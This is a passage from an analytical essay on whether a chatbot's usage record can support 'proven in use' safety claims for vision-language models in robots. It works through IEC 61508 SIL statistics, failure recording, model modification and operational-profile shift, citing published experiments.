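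An ordinary manufacturer could collect enough hours for the lower SILs. A hundred robots running around the clock would collect 300,000 hours in about four months and 3 million in under three and a half years. In *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, Ladkin (2013) imagines a supplier whose hundred temperature sensors have run for somewhat over half a million failure-free hours, which is enough for SIL 1, but a customer who needs SIL 2 would have to wait years. In a message the same month, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013), Ladkin reported that most people considered it implausible for companies to have enough data of the right quality even for SIL 2. Chatbot providers are among the few companies that seem likely to collect enough data easily, though not necessarily of the right quality.

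### A billion queries and 360 errors an hour

A billion image queries without a failure would put the failure probability per query below about 3 in a billion. That is unusually low for any software, which is why it is tempting to argue from a model's popularity.

Real models make mistakes. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that 1% of a model's outputs are wrong and that a robot runs the model ten times a second. The model then produces 36,000 outputs an hour, of which 360 are wrong. If every wrong output were a dangerous failure, the failure rate would be 36 million times the SIL 1 ceiling of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

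More traffic cannot close this gap. A billion logged answers with ten million errors would give a very precise estimate of the error rate, but that rate would still be 1%.

Counting every wrong output as dangerous is too harsh, since a needless stop hurts nobody. A fairer count would consider only the times a hand approaches the blade. If this happens ten times an hour and the model misses one approach in a hundred, the robot has a dangerous failure every ten hours on average, which is still 10,000 times too often for SIL 1.

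Something outside the model, such as a laser scanner, could make the errors harmless. A cheaper option is for the software to stop the arm if the model detects a hand in any of five consecutive pictures. The function then fails only if the model misses the hand in all five. If the misses were independent, the chance of that would be 0.01^5, or 1 in 10 billion. Even with a hand constantly in view, that would give fewer than four dangerous failures per million hours, which is within SIL 1.

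Pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show the same glove under the same lamp, so a model that misses the glove in the first will probably miss it in the next four. In the worst case, the five pictures are no better than one, and the apparent improvement by a factor of 100 million disappears.

The choice of unit also affects which SIL a billion truly failure-free queries would support. One robot processing ten pictures a second makes a billion queries in about 28,000 hours, or just over three years, which is less than a tenth of the 300,000 hours that SIL 1 needs. But if a hand approaches ten times an hour and each query stands for one approach, SIL 1 needs only 3 million failure-free queries, and a billion would be enough for SIL 3.

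The advocate would prefer to count approaches, with some justification, because neighbouring camera frames are nearly identical while photographs from different users are mostly unrelated. But then only pictures that resemble a hand approaching a blade should count. If the service receives 600 million images a year, as in the earlier estimate, and one in 10,000 is relevant, the record grows by 60,000 demands a year. A year without failures would bound the failure probability at 1 in 20,000 approaches. At ten approaches an hour, the resulting bound on the hourly failure rate is 50 times too high for SIL 1.

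Matthew Squair went further in the exchange with Ricque and rejected hours of operation as a measure. Squair argued that a program with a fatal fault could run for a century in surroundings that never trigger it, so for systematic failures one hour of operation is as good as a thousand. This goes too far, because a longer run without failure does show that the trigger is rare in those surroundings. But Squair was right that repeating the same conditions adds little, so a thousand hours at one kitchen counter in daylight provide much less evidence than a thousand hours in varied conditions.

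### Whether a chatbot satisfies the assumptions

The 3/n rule treats each demand as a Bernoulli trial, like the toss of a possibly biased coin. Ladkin and Littlewood write that for software to qualify, its output must depend only on the current input, the outcome of one demand must be independent of earlier ones, and the probability of failure must stay constant.

They also restrict the method to deterministic programs, in which the same input always gives the same output. A chatbot's wording is partly random, so the same photograph may get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. Read literally, the restriction would rule out nearly all chatbot use.

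The mathematics doesn't require such a strict condition. If D(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and q(x) is the probability that the model answers x wrongly with its randomness settings fixed, then a demand fails with probability p = Σ D(x) q(x), summed over all inputs. If the inputs are independent draws and neither D nor the settings change, every demand is a Bernoulli trial with the same p, and the 3/n bound holds. A deterministic program is the special case in which each q(x) is either 0 or 1. Schäbe and Braband also treat a random number generator inside the software the same way as random influences from outside.

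If a robot maker switches off the model's randomness, the model always gives its most probable answer. On a yes-or-no question, it would then always be right about a picture that it used to get right 70% of the time, and always wrong about one that it used to get right 40% of the time. The overall failure probability could rise or fall, and the robot maker could not tell which from the old record.

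Conversations cause a different difficulty, because a chatbot's fifth answer depends on the first four. Ladkin and Littlewood handle this in other software by counting everything the software receives between one reset and the next as a single input. By that reasoning, a whole conversation that starts from a blank state can be one demand, which fails if any answer in it is wrong. Counting this way shortens the record. A billion messages in conversations of ten make 100 million demands, and the bound becomes 3 in 100 million per conversation.

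The reset has to clear what the system kept from earlier runs. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uninitialised to seed its random numbers, so traces of one run remain in the next. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations carries over much more. The provider would have to leave those conversations out or count each user's whole history as one demand.

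A per-conversation figure is also of limited use for a robot that asks the model one fixed question about each picture and then clears the context. For that robot, the provider would do better to use only the first question of each conversation, when the model has no history. The resulting record would be smaller, but its structure would match how the robot uses the model.

Daniels and Tudor mainly object to the assumption of constant failure probability, which they consider unwarranted for most software. One of their examples is a program that works 65,535 times and then fails on the next run because a counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. They accept that the assumption might hold for a simple interlock with no stored state.

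A frozen neural network resembles that interlock because its weights contain no counter or calendar, and it retains nothing from earlier runs when it starts from an empty context. In this respect it suits the statistics better than most conventional programs do. The product around it may not suit them, because a provider can insert the date into the hidden instructions or change how it shrinks large photographs.

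The failure probability p will also drift as users' habits change. If the demands remain independent, a failure-free run still bounds the average p over the period, but it doesn't bound next year's p. The bound on the average holds because a varying p never makes a failure-free run more likely than a constant p with the same average.

Independence can also fail simply because many users submit the same picture. If a thousand people ask a chatbot about a viral picture in one afternoon, the log gains a thousand demands but only one new picture. A provider could easily remove exact copies, but near-copies, such as a thousand photographs of the same new toy, are harder to discount.

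### A looser set of conditions

Schäbe and Braband think the usual conditions are stricter than necessary. In their model, the output may depend on the entire history of inputs, and each software fault produces occasional failures with its own timing. They use a limit theorem by Grigelionis to show that the combined stream of failures approaches a Poisson process, the random process behind the 3/T rule. They compare this to how the sum of many small influences tends towards a bell curve.

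The theorem also assumes that outside events trigger the faults at random, that each fault acts rarely and independently of the others, that the circumstances do not change over time, and that the system restarts after a failure.

The two approaches lead to different conclusions about an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours, whose supplier wants to use it for a SIL 3 function. The table would require 30 million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim because each sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown has probably occurred only once, and they cannot see how anyone would show that the same sequences will occur in future. Schäbe and Braband would require only a representative environment. They seem to have the better argument here, since a sample can represent a population without containing every member, as in an opinion poll.

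The looser approach requires failures to be rare, which is a problem for vision-language models. Schäbe and Braband expect a component to be well tested and reasonably free of errors before the theorem applies. Bensalem and colleagues observe that failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that no one can assume a model might be perfect. At the assumed 1% error rate and ten outputs a second, the model gives a wrong output every ten seconds on average.

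Relaxing the conditions does not shorten the required failure-free record either. Schäbe and Braband give the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without failure by the day before the first incident, while a SIL 1 claim would have needed 300,000 hours.

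### Where counting clean hours stops working

At the strictest safety levels, a failure-free record takes too long to collect. Aviation's most critical systems have a limit of one failure in a billion hours, according to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020). Showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one machine running continuously.

Ladkin and Littlewood cite two 1993 papers, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, for the view that statistical testing alone faces significant obstacles from SIL 2 upwards. In a 2016 talk, also called *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin used both papers to show where the method is practical. It suits the emergency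 shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which operators need less than once a year and which must work 999 times out of 1,000. For an airliner's flight controls, collecting the evidence would take the operating lifetime of a whole fleet, so the method is unsuitable.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even a team that achieved such reliability would not know it until after very extensive use, and they did not expect better mathematics to help. Daniels and Tudor, who quote them, are less pessimistic about aircraft.

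Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly thirty years, no aircraft in passenger service was lost because certified software failed to implement its requirements. That record rests on disciplined development as well as hours flown.

A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need more than three years to accumulate the 1.2 billion hours required for ASIL D. Under Daniels and Tudor's rule, any software change restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. Without that justification, the developer would have to leave the model unchanged for the whole period.

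## Whether the robot runs the same model and whether its failures were recorded

Robot makers usually train the model further on robot data, and many also remove some of its layers or compress it to fit the robot's computer. Whether a chatbot's history of use counts as evidence for the robot therefore depends on how much of the chatbot's model the robot still uses.

In a 2013 reply to Ladkin on a system safety mailing list, Nancy Leveson of MIT wrote that any change in the software, the hardware, the controlled system or the environment invalidates all earlier experience, unless someone can prove that the change won't lead to an accident. Her example was the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4 but flew a steeper trajectory. The software contributed to the rocket's explosion despite all its earlier flights on Ariane 4. ISO 26262 is more lenient because it accepts an analysis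 of each change, but under either rule the robot maker has to know what changed.

### What is left of the original model

SmolVLA, a small open controller, comes close to running an unchanged model. According to *ELMO* (2026), which uses SmolVLA for comparison, its backbone is the first 16 layers of SmolVLM2-500M-Video-Instruct, frozen so that training on robot data doesn't alter their weights. Training changes only the action expert and the parts that take in the robot's state and put out actions. An engineer could compare the files to confirm that the backbone's weights are unchanged. At the same numerical precision, the 16 layers should compute the same features from a picture as they did in the original model.

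According to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, a tutorial on running the GR00T N1.7 controller on a robot's computer, the software downloads Cosmos-Reason2-2B separately and drops 12 of its 28 language layers. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (Kurihara and Sunamoto, 2026) compared a released version of GR00T N1.7 with the public Cosmos model tensor by tensor, a tensor being a block of learned numbers. All 176 tensors in the 16 remaining language layers differed, as did 477 of the 494 in the whole backbone. The count doesn't show how large the changes are, but a reader who relied on the tutorial alone could easily conclude that the 16 layers were the public ones.

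NVIDIA froze this backbone only for the last round of training, on the test tasks, so a claim that a backbone is frozen should specify when. Cosmos-Reason2 also derives from Alibaba's Qwen, and anyone who wanted to count Qwen's use in chatbots as evidence for GR00T would have to account for at least two rounds of retraining. Even GR00T's own history is hard to carry forward to N1.7, because N1.6 used a different backbone, Eagle, according to the model card for NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026).

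The controller in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) keeps the backbone's architecture but not its weights. Its developers freeze the backbone for the first 113,400 training steps, then train the whole model for another 150,000, mixing in ordinary image-understanding examples to preserve its perception and reasoning. This may well protect its average ability, but a retrained model can keep the same test score while getting different pictures wrong, and those new errors can't be identified from the original model's record.

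An integrator who wants to preserve a model's history by freezing its backbone has to choose a controller designed to work with a frozen backbone. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) reports that OpenVLA-OFT doesn't work with one, because the extra tokens it feeds to the model start at zero and are never trained. VLA-Adapter's own design does work with a frozen backbone.

### Features instead of words

Even with frozen weights, a backbone produces a different output in a robot than in a chatbot. People judged the chatbot by its text, but GR00T N1.7 discards the upper layers that finish the text and passes on the output of layer 16. The controllers in *VLAFlow* (2026) start directly from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, and their action expert takes in the language network's stored internal values. Some designs also keep the text output, which according to *Physical AI* lets the backbone write out its reasoning alongside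 the actions. An engineer could compare that text with the chatbot's, but the action expert produces the movements.

The advocate can fairly reply that, in the full model, the later layers receive the picture only through layer 16, so the features there must contain the necessary information whenever the model names an object correctly. This is a good argument, but the action expert still has to use that information properly.

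In Kurihara and Sunamoto's main experiment, GR00T N1.7 had to pick up one of two bowls in a simulated kitchen and put it on a plate. The instruction identified the bowl by its location. The robot succeeded in all 50 attempts when the instruction named the "wooden cabinet", as in training, but in only 169 of 250 (67.6%) when it used one of five synonyms, such as "sideboard" or "bureau".

Kurihara and Sunamoto also asked the parent model, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which bowl a reworded instruction meant. Across four tasks it favoured the right bowl in 199 of 200 cases, though 50 of those cases didn't really test the synonym. The robot still failed 81 attempts at the cabinet task, which no one would have expected from these answers alone. It usually did choose the right bowl. None of the failed attempts went to the wrong one, and 54 came within 10 centimetres of the right one.

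Retraining only the connector, a module between the backbone and the action generator, largely fixed this. Retraining it on more varied instructions gave a completion rate for unfamiliar synonyms 17 to 21 percentage points higher than the same retraining on the original wording. Kurihara and Sunamoto leave open where the failure originates, but since a repair outside the backbone was enough, even a perfect record for the backbone might not have revealed the problem.

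### Compression and the rest of the product

The fastest version of GR00T N1.7 described by Jetson AI Lab stores most of the language network's weights as 4-bit numbers and the image encoder's as 8-bit. Together with other optimisations, this cuts the time per prediction from about 125 to 40 milliseconds. The mean absolute error of the predicted movements over five recorded trajectories rose by about a fifth, from 0.0131 to 0.0158, but task success stayed on par with the original.

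The result from five trajectories is reassuring for a robot that folds laundry, but it can't show whether compression has introduced a failure that might occur once in 100,000 hours, which matters for a safety function. Developers also have to rebuild the compressed model for each type of graphics processor, so a fleet with two generations of computer runs two versions.

Besides adding hidden instructions, a provider may run filters that block or replace some of a chatbot's answers. If a filter stops a bad answer, the user never sees the failure, so the product's record looks better than the model's. A robot maker who uses the model without the filter is exposed to those failures.

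Some dependencies are hard to find even when people look for them. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had explicitly tried to avoid any dependency on GPS signals and assured assessors that the software had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. A chatbot might similarly depend on how its provider resizes photographs before the model processes them.

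### Why every failure has to be on record

Ladkin's imaginary temperature sensor illustrates problems with both sameness and records. The sensors have run for half a million hours without a recorded failure, but the supplier has to replace some discontinued chips with newer ones that should behave identically. A new customer's plant regularly gets very hot, and there the new chips raise more errors than the old ones did, sometimes four at once. The software has never had to handle that many. The memory for logging them overflows, and the sensor stops working about once every two weeks. SIL 1 would allow this about once in eleven years. Because the fault was in the logger, Ladkin asks whether the logger could have correctly recorded its own failure.

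Ladkin and Littlewood say the statistics apply only if failure detection was perfect. The records must include every failure, even one masked by another, and no false alarms.

Missing failures raise the upper bound from the earlier calculation. If each demand fails with probability p, and each failure reaches the log with probability r, then a demand adds a failure to the log with probability pr. If the log contains no failures after n demands, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that pr is below about 3/n, and therefore that p is below about 3/(nr).

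If users report one in every 10,000 failures, 600 million images without a report bound the failure probability at 1 in 20,000, the same bound that 60,000 fully checked images with no failures would give. If the reporting rate is unknown, the empty log gives no bound.

### What happens to a chatbot's mistakes

People often ask about a photograph because they don't know the answer, so seeing it doesn't make them as good at noticing errors as the advocate argued. Someone who photographs a mushroom to find out what it is can't judge the reply, and a blind person who wants a description of a room can't compare it with the picture. Users who can check the reply will mostly check the part they asked about.

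An omission like that of the child at the kerb goes unrecorded. Suppose a user asks for a caption for a birthday photograph, and the model suggests "a chocolate cake on a kitchen table" without mentioning the child's hand beside the cake knife. The user posts the caption, and nothing in the provider's log marks the omission, so r is probably close to zero for hands near blades.

Other errors become dangerous only when a robot acts on them. A chatbot that says the kettle is on the wrong side of the mug causes no harm, but the same mistake could send a robot's gripper into the kettle. The provider couldn't have sorted such errors by danger when they happened because, as Ladkin explains, that requires analyzing the system that will use the component.

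Existing records were made for other purposes. User ratings are voluntary, and a thumbs-down can mean that the user disliked the tone of a correct answer. Server logs can contain the picture and the reply, but not the right answer. Providers also commonly delete conversations after a set period or at the user's request, and under some business contracts they keep nothing, so a year's evidence may be gone before an assessor asks for it.

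Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather mainly harms that reached the press, so an incomplete cake caption would not appear there. They also don't count how often people used a model without harm, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

Open models often have no central record of failures, because people run them on their own computers and have no general duty to report errors to the developer. NVIDIA requires users to accept a licence before they download Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which may help it track who has the model but does not inform it of the model's errors. A company that runs Qwen in a warehouse may keep excellent records, but a robot maker elsewhere will probably never see them.

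Neither SmolVLA nor Gemini Robotics ER 2 clearly gives the advocate both an unchanged model and a record of its failures. There is a good case that SmolVLA's frozen backbone is the same model, but it is an open model and nobody collects its errors centrally. Google could log every image that Gemini 3.5 Flash processes on Google's servers. But Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google built on that model, leaves movement to another controller, and its model card doesn't establish that the two models have identical weights.

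### The reactor software and Thomas's proposal

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once faced a claim that software was suitable for new power reactors because it had operated for four or five decades without any failures. Loebl (2013) recalled in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* that the claim came from a US company and its partner, who wanted to use their software in the reactors. Andy Loebl, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, belonged to a group that studied proven in use for the Commission from 2008 to 2010, and his task was to find grounds for accepting or rejecting the claim. He doesn't name the companies or give the outcome in his message.

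One installation running continuously for forty years accumulates about 350,000 hours, just enough for SIL 1 if there were no failures. But a company that had lost its failure reports could also claim zero failures. Over forty years, staff retire, paper records disappear, and operators restart misbehaving equipment without writing down why. The software would also have had to stay the same throughout, and Leveson doubted that anyone knew of non-trivial software that had gone unchanged for decades.

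Loebl attached working notes, which he said were not original work. They give "Undetected software fault, leading to loss of flight control" as an example of a poor hazard description. Many undetected faults don't lead to loss of flight control, so the description gives engineers little to act on. The better version in the notes includes the faulty module, the timing error, the lost output and the phase of flight. A chatbot complaint that consists only of "wrong answer" also gives engineers little to act on.

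Martyn Thomas, replying to Ladkin in June 2013, proposed four mandatory steps before any software could become part of a safety-related system:

1. An independent auditor certifies that the company's process for recording failures and software changes is good enough to justify the proven-in-use claim.
2. The company keeps that process in place, and an independent auditor checks it every year.
3. The company reports every failure, every software change and every unforeseen change in the operating environment to an independent assessor. The assessor decides whether the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, still holds.
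4. If it doesn't hold, the owner makes the system safe by other means or withdraws it until it meets the safety criteria again.

Thomas wanted to prevent companies from hiding problems and to make the system's owner bear the risk of a false claim. The proposal begins with the recording process, which seems right because a count of zero failures means little until someone has checked how the company counts them.

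Ladkin liked the suggestions but thought they would have to be written into law, because they cost more than current practice and no company would start unless all had to. Ricque was more pessimistic and told him that without regulation the first two steps would never happen. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with today's large models, whose providers have so much market power that establishing the trustworthiness of the model itself depends on pressure from regulators or the market. A small robot company can't supply much of that pressure alone.

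### What a provider would have to log, label and disclose

Ricque also knew of no manufacturer in the industries behind IEC 61508 that had a solid process for collecting data from users. Most manufacturers didn't know where their equipment was installed, and users usually threw away failed circuit boards. The advocate can fairly reply that chatbot providers are much better placed to collect this data, because their server logs can match each demand to a model version.

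The count is evidence only if somebody establishes which answers were right. The provider could draw a random sample of pictures and have people label them without seeing the model's answers. If the model made no errors on m labelled pictures, the bound on the failure probability is 3/m, however many billions of unlabelled pictures are in the log.

For the bread-slicing robot with ten approaches an hour, SIL 1 needs about 3 million relevant pictures without a failure. At one minute each, labelling them would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 28 people for a year, which a large provider could afford. Finding the pictures would be harder, because at the earlier estimate of 60,000 relevant pictures a year it would take 50 years. If the model were wrong on 1% of the pictures, the reviewers would also find about 30,000 failures. They would miss others, because a hand that the model overlooks in a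 dim photograph is also easy for a tired reviewer to overlook.

Each log entry would have to identify the exact weights, numerical precision, hardware, hidden instructions and image processing, and include any answer that a filter blocked. Without these details, an assessor could blame the wrong component. Leveson recalled a study in which degrading hardware overwhelmed the software's error handling, causing a burst of operating-system errors. Because the errors seemed to precede the hardware failure, the software appeared to have caused it.

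The provider would then have to give an independent assessor the sampling method, the labels, all known failures and a history of every change. Aviation has some precedent for using such data. In the same exchange with Ladkin, John Spriggs pointed out that DO-178C, the aviation software standard, allows the use of actual error rates from a product's service history.

Privacy may be the hardest thing to reconcile with all this. A provider can label pictures soon after they arrive and then delete them, but the labels will cover only the dangers people had thought of by then. A robot maker with a new safety function would need people to look at the old pictures again. The provider would therefore have to keep photographs of its users' kitchens and children for years, in case a robot maker later needs them.

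## Whether chatbot and captioning use is relevant to a robot

Even if a provider kept those photographs, labelled them correctly and found no failures by a model that never changed, the record would contain only pictures that people chose to show a chatbot. The relevance premise is that such a record also predicts how well the model will handle a robot's pictures. The case for credit depends on this premise more than on the other four.

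### Why a failure probability needs a profile

An operational profile is the relative frequency with which each kind of input and condition occurs in use. A model might always find a bare hand but miss half of all hands in oven gloves. If one chatbot picture in a million shows a gloved hand, the model fails on one picture in 2 million. In a bakery where half the pictures show gloved hands, the same model fails on one picture in four. A failure probability therefore means little without a stated operational profile.

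Measurements on a real controller show the same dependence. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo R1, an open driving controller with 10 billion parameters, on 1,996 recorded clips. Its planned path missed the correct one by an average of 1.31 metres when keeping to a lane and 3.11 metres when turning right, although only 40 clips showed right turns. A record gathered mostly on motorways would understate this controller's error in towns.

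Priyadershi and Frtunikj also disturbed the camera images with noise, fog and brightness changes, and the effects differed between driving tasks in ways that an average over all driving would hide. The controller tolerated more noise when approaching a stop signal than when keeping to a lane. But when a disturbance changed the controller's stated reason for its action, 11.8% of the errors at stop signals fell into the two most severe bands, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping.

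Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future profile must be identical to the recorded one, much as TS 61508-3-1 does with its condition on relative frequency. They use software with a maintenance mode to show why "nearly identical" isn't enough. A particular combination of inputs switches the software into this mode, which lets engineers inspect its internal data but stops it performing its critical function. The developer knows the combination, but the customer may not. The developer leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history, which seems sensible because they aren't normal operation. If the customer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the software fails each time, even though the old and new profiles differ at only one point.

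Engineers can't list the pictures on which a model fails, so it may fail on any kind of picture missing from its usage record, even though nobody builds a maintenance mode into how it handles pictures.

The log of the operating system with 100 million failure-free hours contains clock times. The same moment never occurs twice, so the logged inputs can't recur unless someone first converts the times to intervals. Anyone comparing a robot's video with a chatbot's log likewise has to decide which details to ignore.

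Schäbe and Braband ask only for a representative environment, but even that would have ruled out reusing Ariane 4's guidance software on Ariane 5. Ariane 5's developers cut back their testing because of the software's good record. The original programmers hadn't protected one value, related to horizontal movement, against overflow because they thought physical limits or a wide margin would prevent it. Ariane 5's greater horizontal acceleration made the value overflow, which crashed both the main and backup guidance computers. In the mailing-list exchange with Ricque, Ladkin commented that the new inputs didn't overlap with the old ones at all.

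### How the two profiles differ

The table compares a chatbot or captioning service with the bread-slicing robot, whose software uses one fixed question for each camera picture: is a hand within reach of the blade?

| | Chatbot or captioning service | Bread-slicing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | A person frames it and can retake a blurred one | The camera supplies it, however dark or blurred |
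| Question | Open, and often a hint about the picture | The same every time |
| Output used | Sentences, which the user reads as a whole | "Yes" or "no", or internal features |
| Timing | Whenever the user likes; a few seconds' wait is fine | Several times a second, with a deadline |
| Check before anyone acts | A person reads the answer | None |
| Cost of an error | Usually a wrong or incomplete answer | Possibly an injury |

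The pictures people send to chatbots also differ in subject from those a robot's camera takes. *VisionArena* (2024) collects 230,000 real conversations between users and vision-language models, and groups 50,000 of the English ones by topic. People mostly wanted the model to help with maths and code, name paintings and places, analyse a table or diagram, explain a funny picture, or write a story based on an image. Most questions required the model to read text. A model with an excellent record on homework sheets can still fail to detect a hand near a blade.

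A user's question often contains part of the answer. Someone who asks which switch in a fuse box has tripped has already told the model that the picture shows a fuse box. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested 12 models on driving questions with clean pictures, corrupted pictures and no pictures. Corruption lowered people's scores considerably but left most models' scores about the same, which suggests that the models took many of their answers from the wording of the questions. The robot's fixed question contains no hint about whether a hand is there.

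The person who reads a chatbot's answer is a safeguard, and the chatbot's record doesn't show how often this safeguard prevented harm. If a model says that a pan is cool enough to touch, most people will still hold a hand over it first, so the absence of burns is partly due to the user's caution. A robot that acts directly on the answer doesn't have that protection.

### How a bound changes with the profile

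An engineer can calculate how much a change of profile weakens a failure-free record. The engineer first sorts the inputs into classes, such as "gloved hand near a blade" and "everything else". For each class i, let pᵢ be its share of past demands, qᵢ its share of future demands and fᵢ the probability that the model fails on a demand of that class.

The failure probability in past use is the sum of pᵢfᵢ over all classes. After N demands without a failure, the 3/n rule bounds this sum at about 3/N with 95% confidence. The failure probability in future use is the sum of qᵢfᵢ. Each term qᵢfᵢ equals (qᵢ/pᵢ) × pᵢfᵢ, so the future sum can't exceed the past sum multiplied by the largest ratio qᵢ/pᵢ. The bound for future use is therefore about 3/N times that ratio.

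Suppose a model has answered a billion demands without a failure, which bounds its failure probability at 3 × 10⁻⁹. One in a million of those demands showed a hand near a blade, but half of the robot's demands will show one. The robot's share is 0.5 divided by 0.000001, or 500,000, times the old share, so the new bound is 1.5 × 10⁻³. The bound rises this much because only 1,000 of the billion demands showed a hand near a blade. A thousand successes bound the failure probability for such demands at 3 in 1,000, and they make up half of the robot's demands.

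At ten demands an hour, a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³ dangerous failures per demand means up to 0.015 dangerous failures an hour, 1,500 times the SIL 1 limit. The same billion demands looked sufficient for SIL 3 before the change of profile.

Past use can't bound the failure rate for a class of input that never occurred in it, because the model might fail on every example. If 2% of the robot's pictures show a hand reflected in a steel worktop, and no user ever sent such a picture, no number of other pictures can bring the bound on the overall failure rate below 2%. Ariane 5's horizontal movement was also a class that had never occurred in past use.

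Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, prove this rule for systems such as those that shut down nuclear reactors. They interpret the ratio as the factor by which to discount the evidence. Dividing the billion demands by 500,000 leaves 2,000 "relevant" ones to support the claim about the robot.

They also show that undertesting one class of inputs can greatly weaken a bound, and that a few hundred more tests can restore most of it. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, which bounds its failure probability at about 1 in 1,000. One class had only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that class makes up 10.2% of real demands, the bound rises to about 50 in 1,000. Another 300 tests of that class lower it to roughly 2 in 1,000. By this reasoning, a few hundred staged photographs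 of gloved hands could strengthen the robot's safety claim more than another hundred million chatbot pictures.

The calculation assumes that fᵢ, the failure probability within a class, is the same in both uses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this type of change a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Its example is a camera that moves from day to night. Even then, "gloved hand" is too broad a class if users photograph gloves in good light and the robot's camera films them in shadow. And if the robot asks a different question or uses the model's internal features instead of its words, the model is doing a different job, so reweighting the old record doesn't help.

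Bishop's earlier paper, *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), starts with a bound on the chance that a single fault stays hidden for T tests and then causes a failure on the next. This chance is less than 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, however often the fault causes failures, because a fault that causes frequent failures would probably show up during the tests and one that causes rare failures is unlikely to cause one on the next. Bishop then rescales the bound by how much more often the new use runs each part of the code, averaged over the program's lines.

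Bishop tested this on a program that decides whether to shut down a reactor, feeding it 10,000 sets of random inputs from each of three profiles. If the test inputs were mostly mid-range and the real inputs were mostly near the extremes, the bound rose by a factor of 346. Swapping the two profiles raised it only about sixfold, because extreme inputs exercise more of the program's checks. Bishop also used the program's 12 known faults to check two changes of profile, and the failure probability stayed below the rescaled bound both times.

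This version doesn't work for an ordinary neural network, which performs almost the same multiplications for every picture. The code runs equally often for a homework sheet and for a hand near a blade, so Bishop's formula would leave the bound unchanged. Bishop recognised that failures can become more common without any part of the program running more often. For a vision-language model, an engineer has to classify the inputs directly.

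Bishop's work does give the advocate a good statistical argument from the breadth of chatbot use. In the exchange with Ricque, Bishop warned that a radically different profile can cause a "massive increase" in the failure rate. But testing that covers every part of a program fairly makes the rate much less sensitive to such changes, and Bishop added that use under several different profiles comes a little closer to that ideal. However, a robot's safety depends on a few kinds of picture, and the record may contain very few examples of those.

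### What models do with a robot's pictures

If chatbot use were a good guide, general-purpose models should cope with pictures from robots without much further training. Several experiments have tested this.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) sorted 1,243 pictures from a mobile robot's camera by hand into four levels of danger, according to how close people were. They tested three small open models on the same task: Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, InternVL3.5 with 4 billion and SmolVLM2 with 2.2 billion. Before any tuning, the models' weighted F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were 0.21 to 0.23, below the 0.25 for random guessing.

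InternVL recognised 2.6% of the high-danger pictures, SmolVLM 1.6% and Qwen 39.5%. Qwen reached 79% after some tuning and with a more elaborate prompt, but it then raised many false alarms. Training on 200 extra pictures hardly changed the overall scores. Rudas and Kuzmenko also had the models draw a box around the person. The boxes fitted no better on pictures that the models had rated correctly, so a right answer didn't show that the model had found the person in danger.

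These models are small, and larger ones may well do better. But the backbones of π0.7 and GR00T N1.7 are about as small, and GR00T N1.7's descends from a later Qwen model.

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families, using 34,912 frames recorded by three kinds of robot. Each model had to classify the situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best configuration was right 73% of the time, but 72% of the frames were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have been right nearly as often.

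None of the 96 configurations recognised more than 1.06% (about 15) of the 1,419 unsafe frames, in which the robot was touching something or extremely close to it. The models may have given some of the missed frames the middle label, "potentially unsafe", and a robot could still slow down for that. Farooq and colleagues count that label as a warning and conclude that such models can support early safety monitoring, with InternVL often the better at warning in time. Adding readings from the robot's motion and distance sensors raised the share of potentially unsafe frames that Qwen caught from 31% to 50%. These results make a reasonable case for using the models as a supplementary warning, but they aren't evidence that the models could be trusted to stop a blade.

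Larger commercial models also had trouble. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on short clips of a simulated robot sharing a home with a person. In the first task, the models had to classify the robot as safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the second, they had to warn of a collision about to happen. The best F1 scores, averaged over the three answers, were 56% and 51%, respectively. A human expert scored 74% and 75% on some of the same clips.

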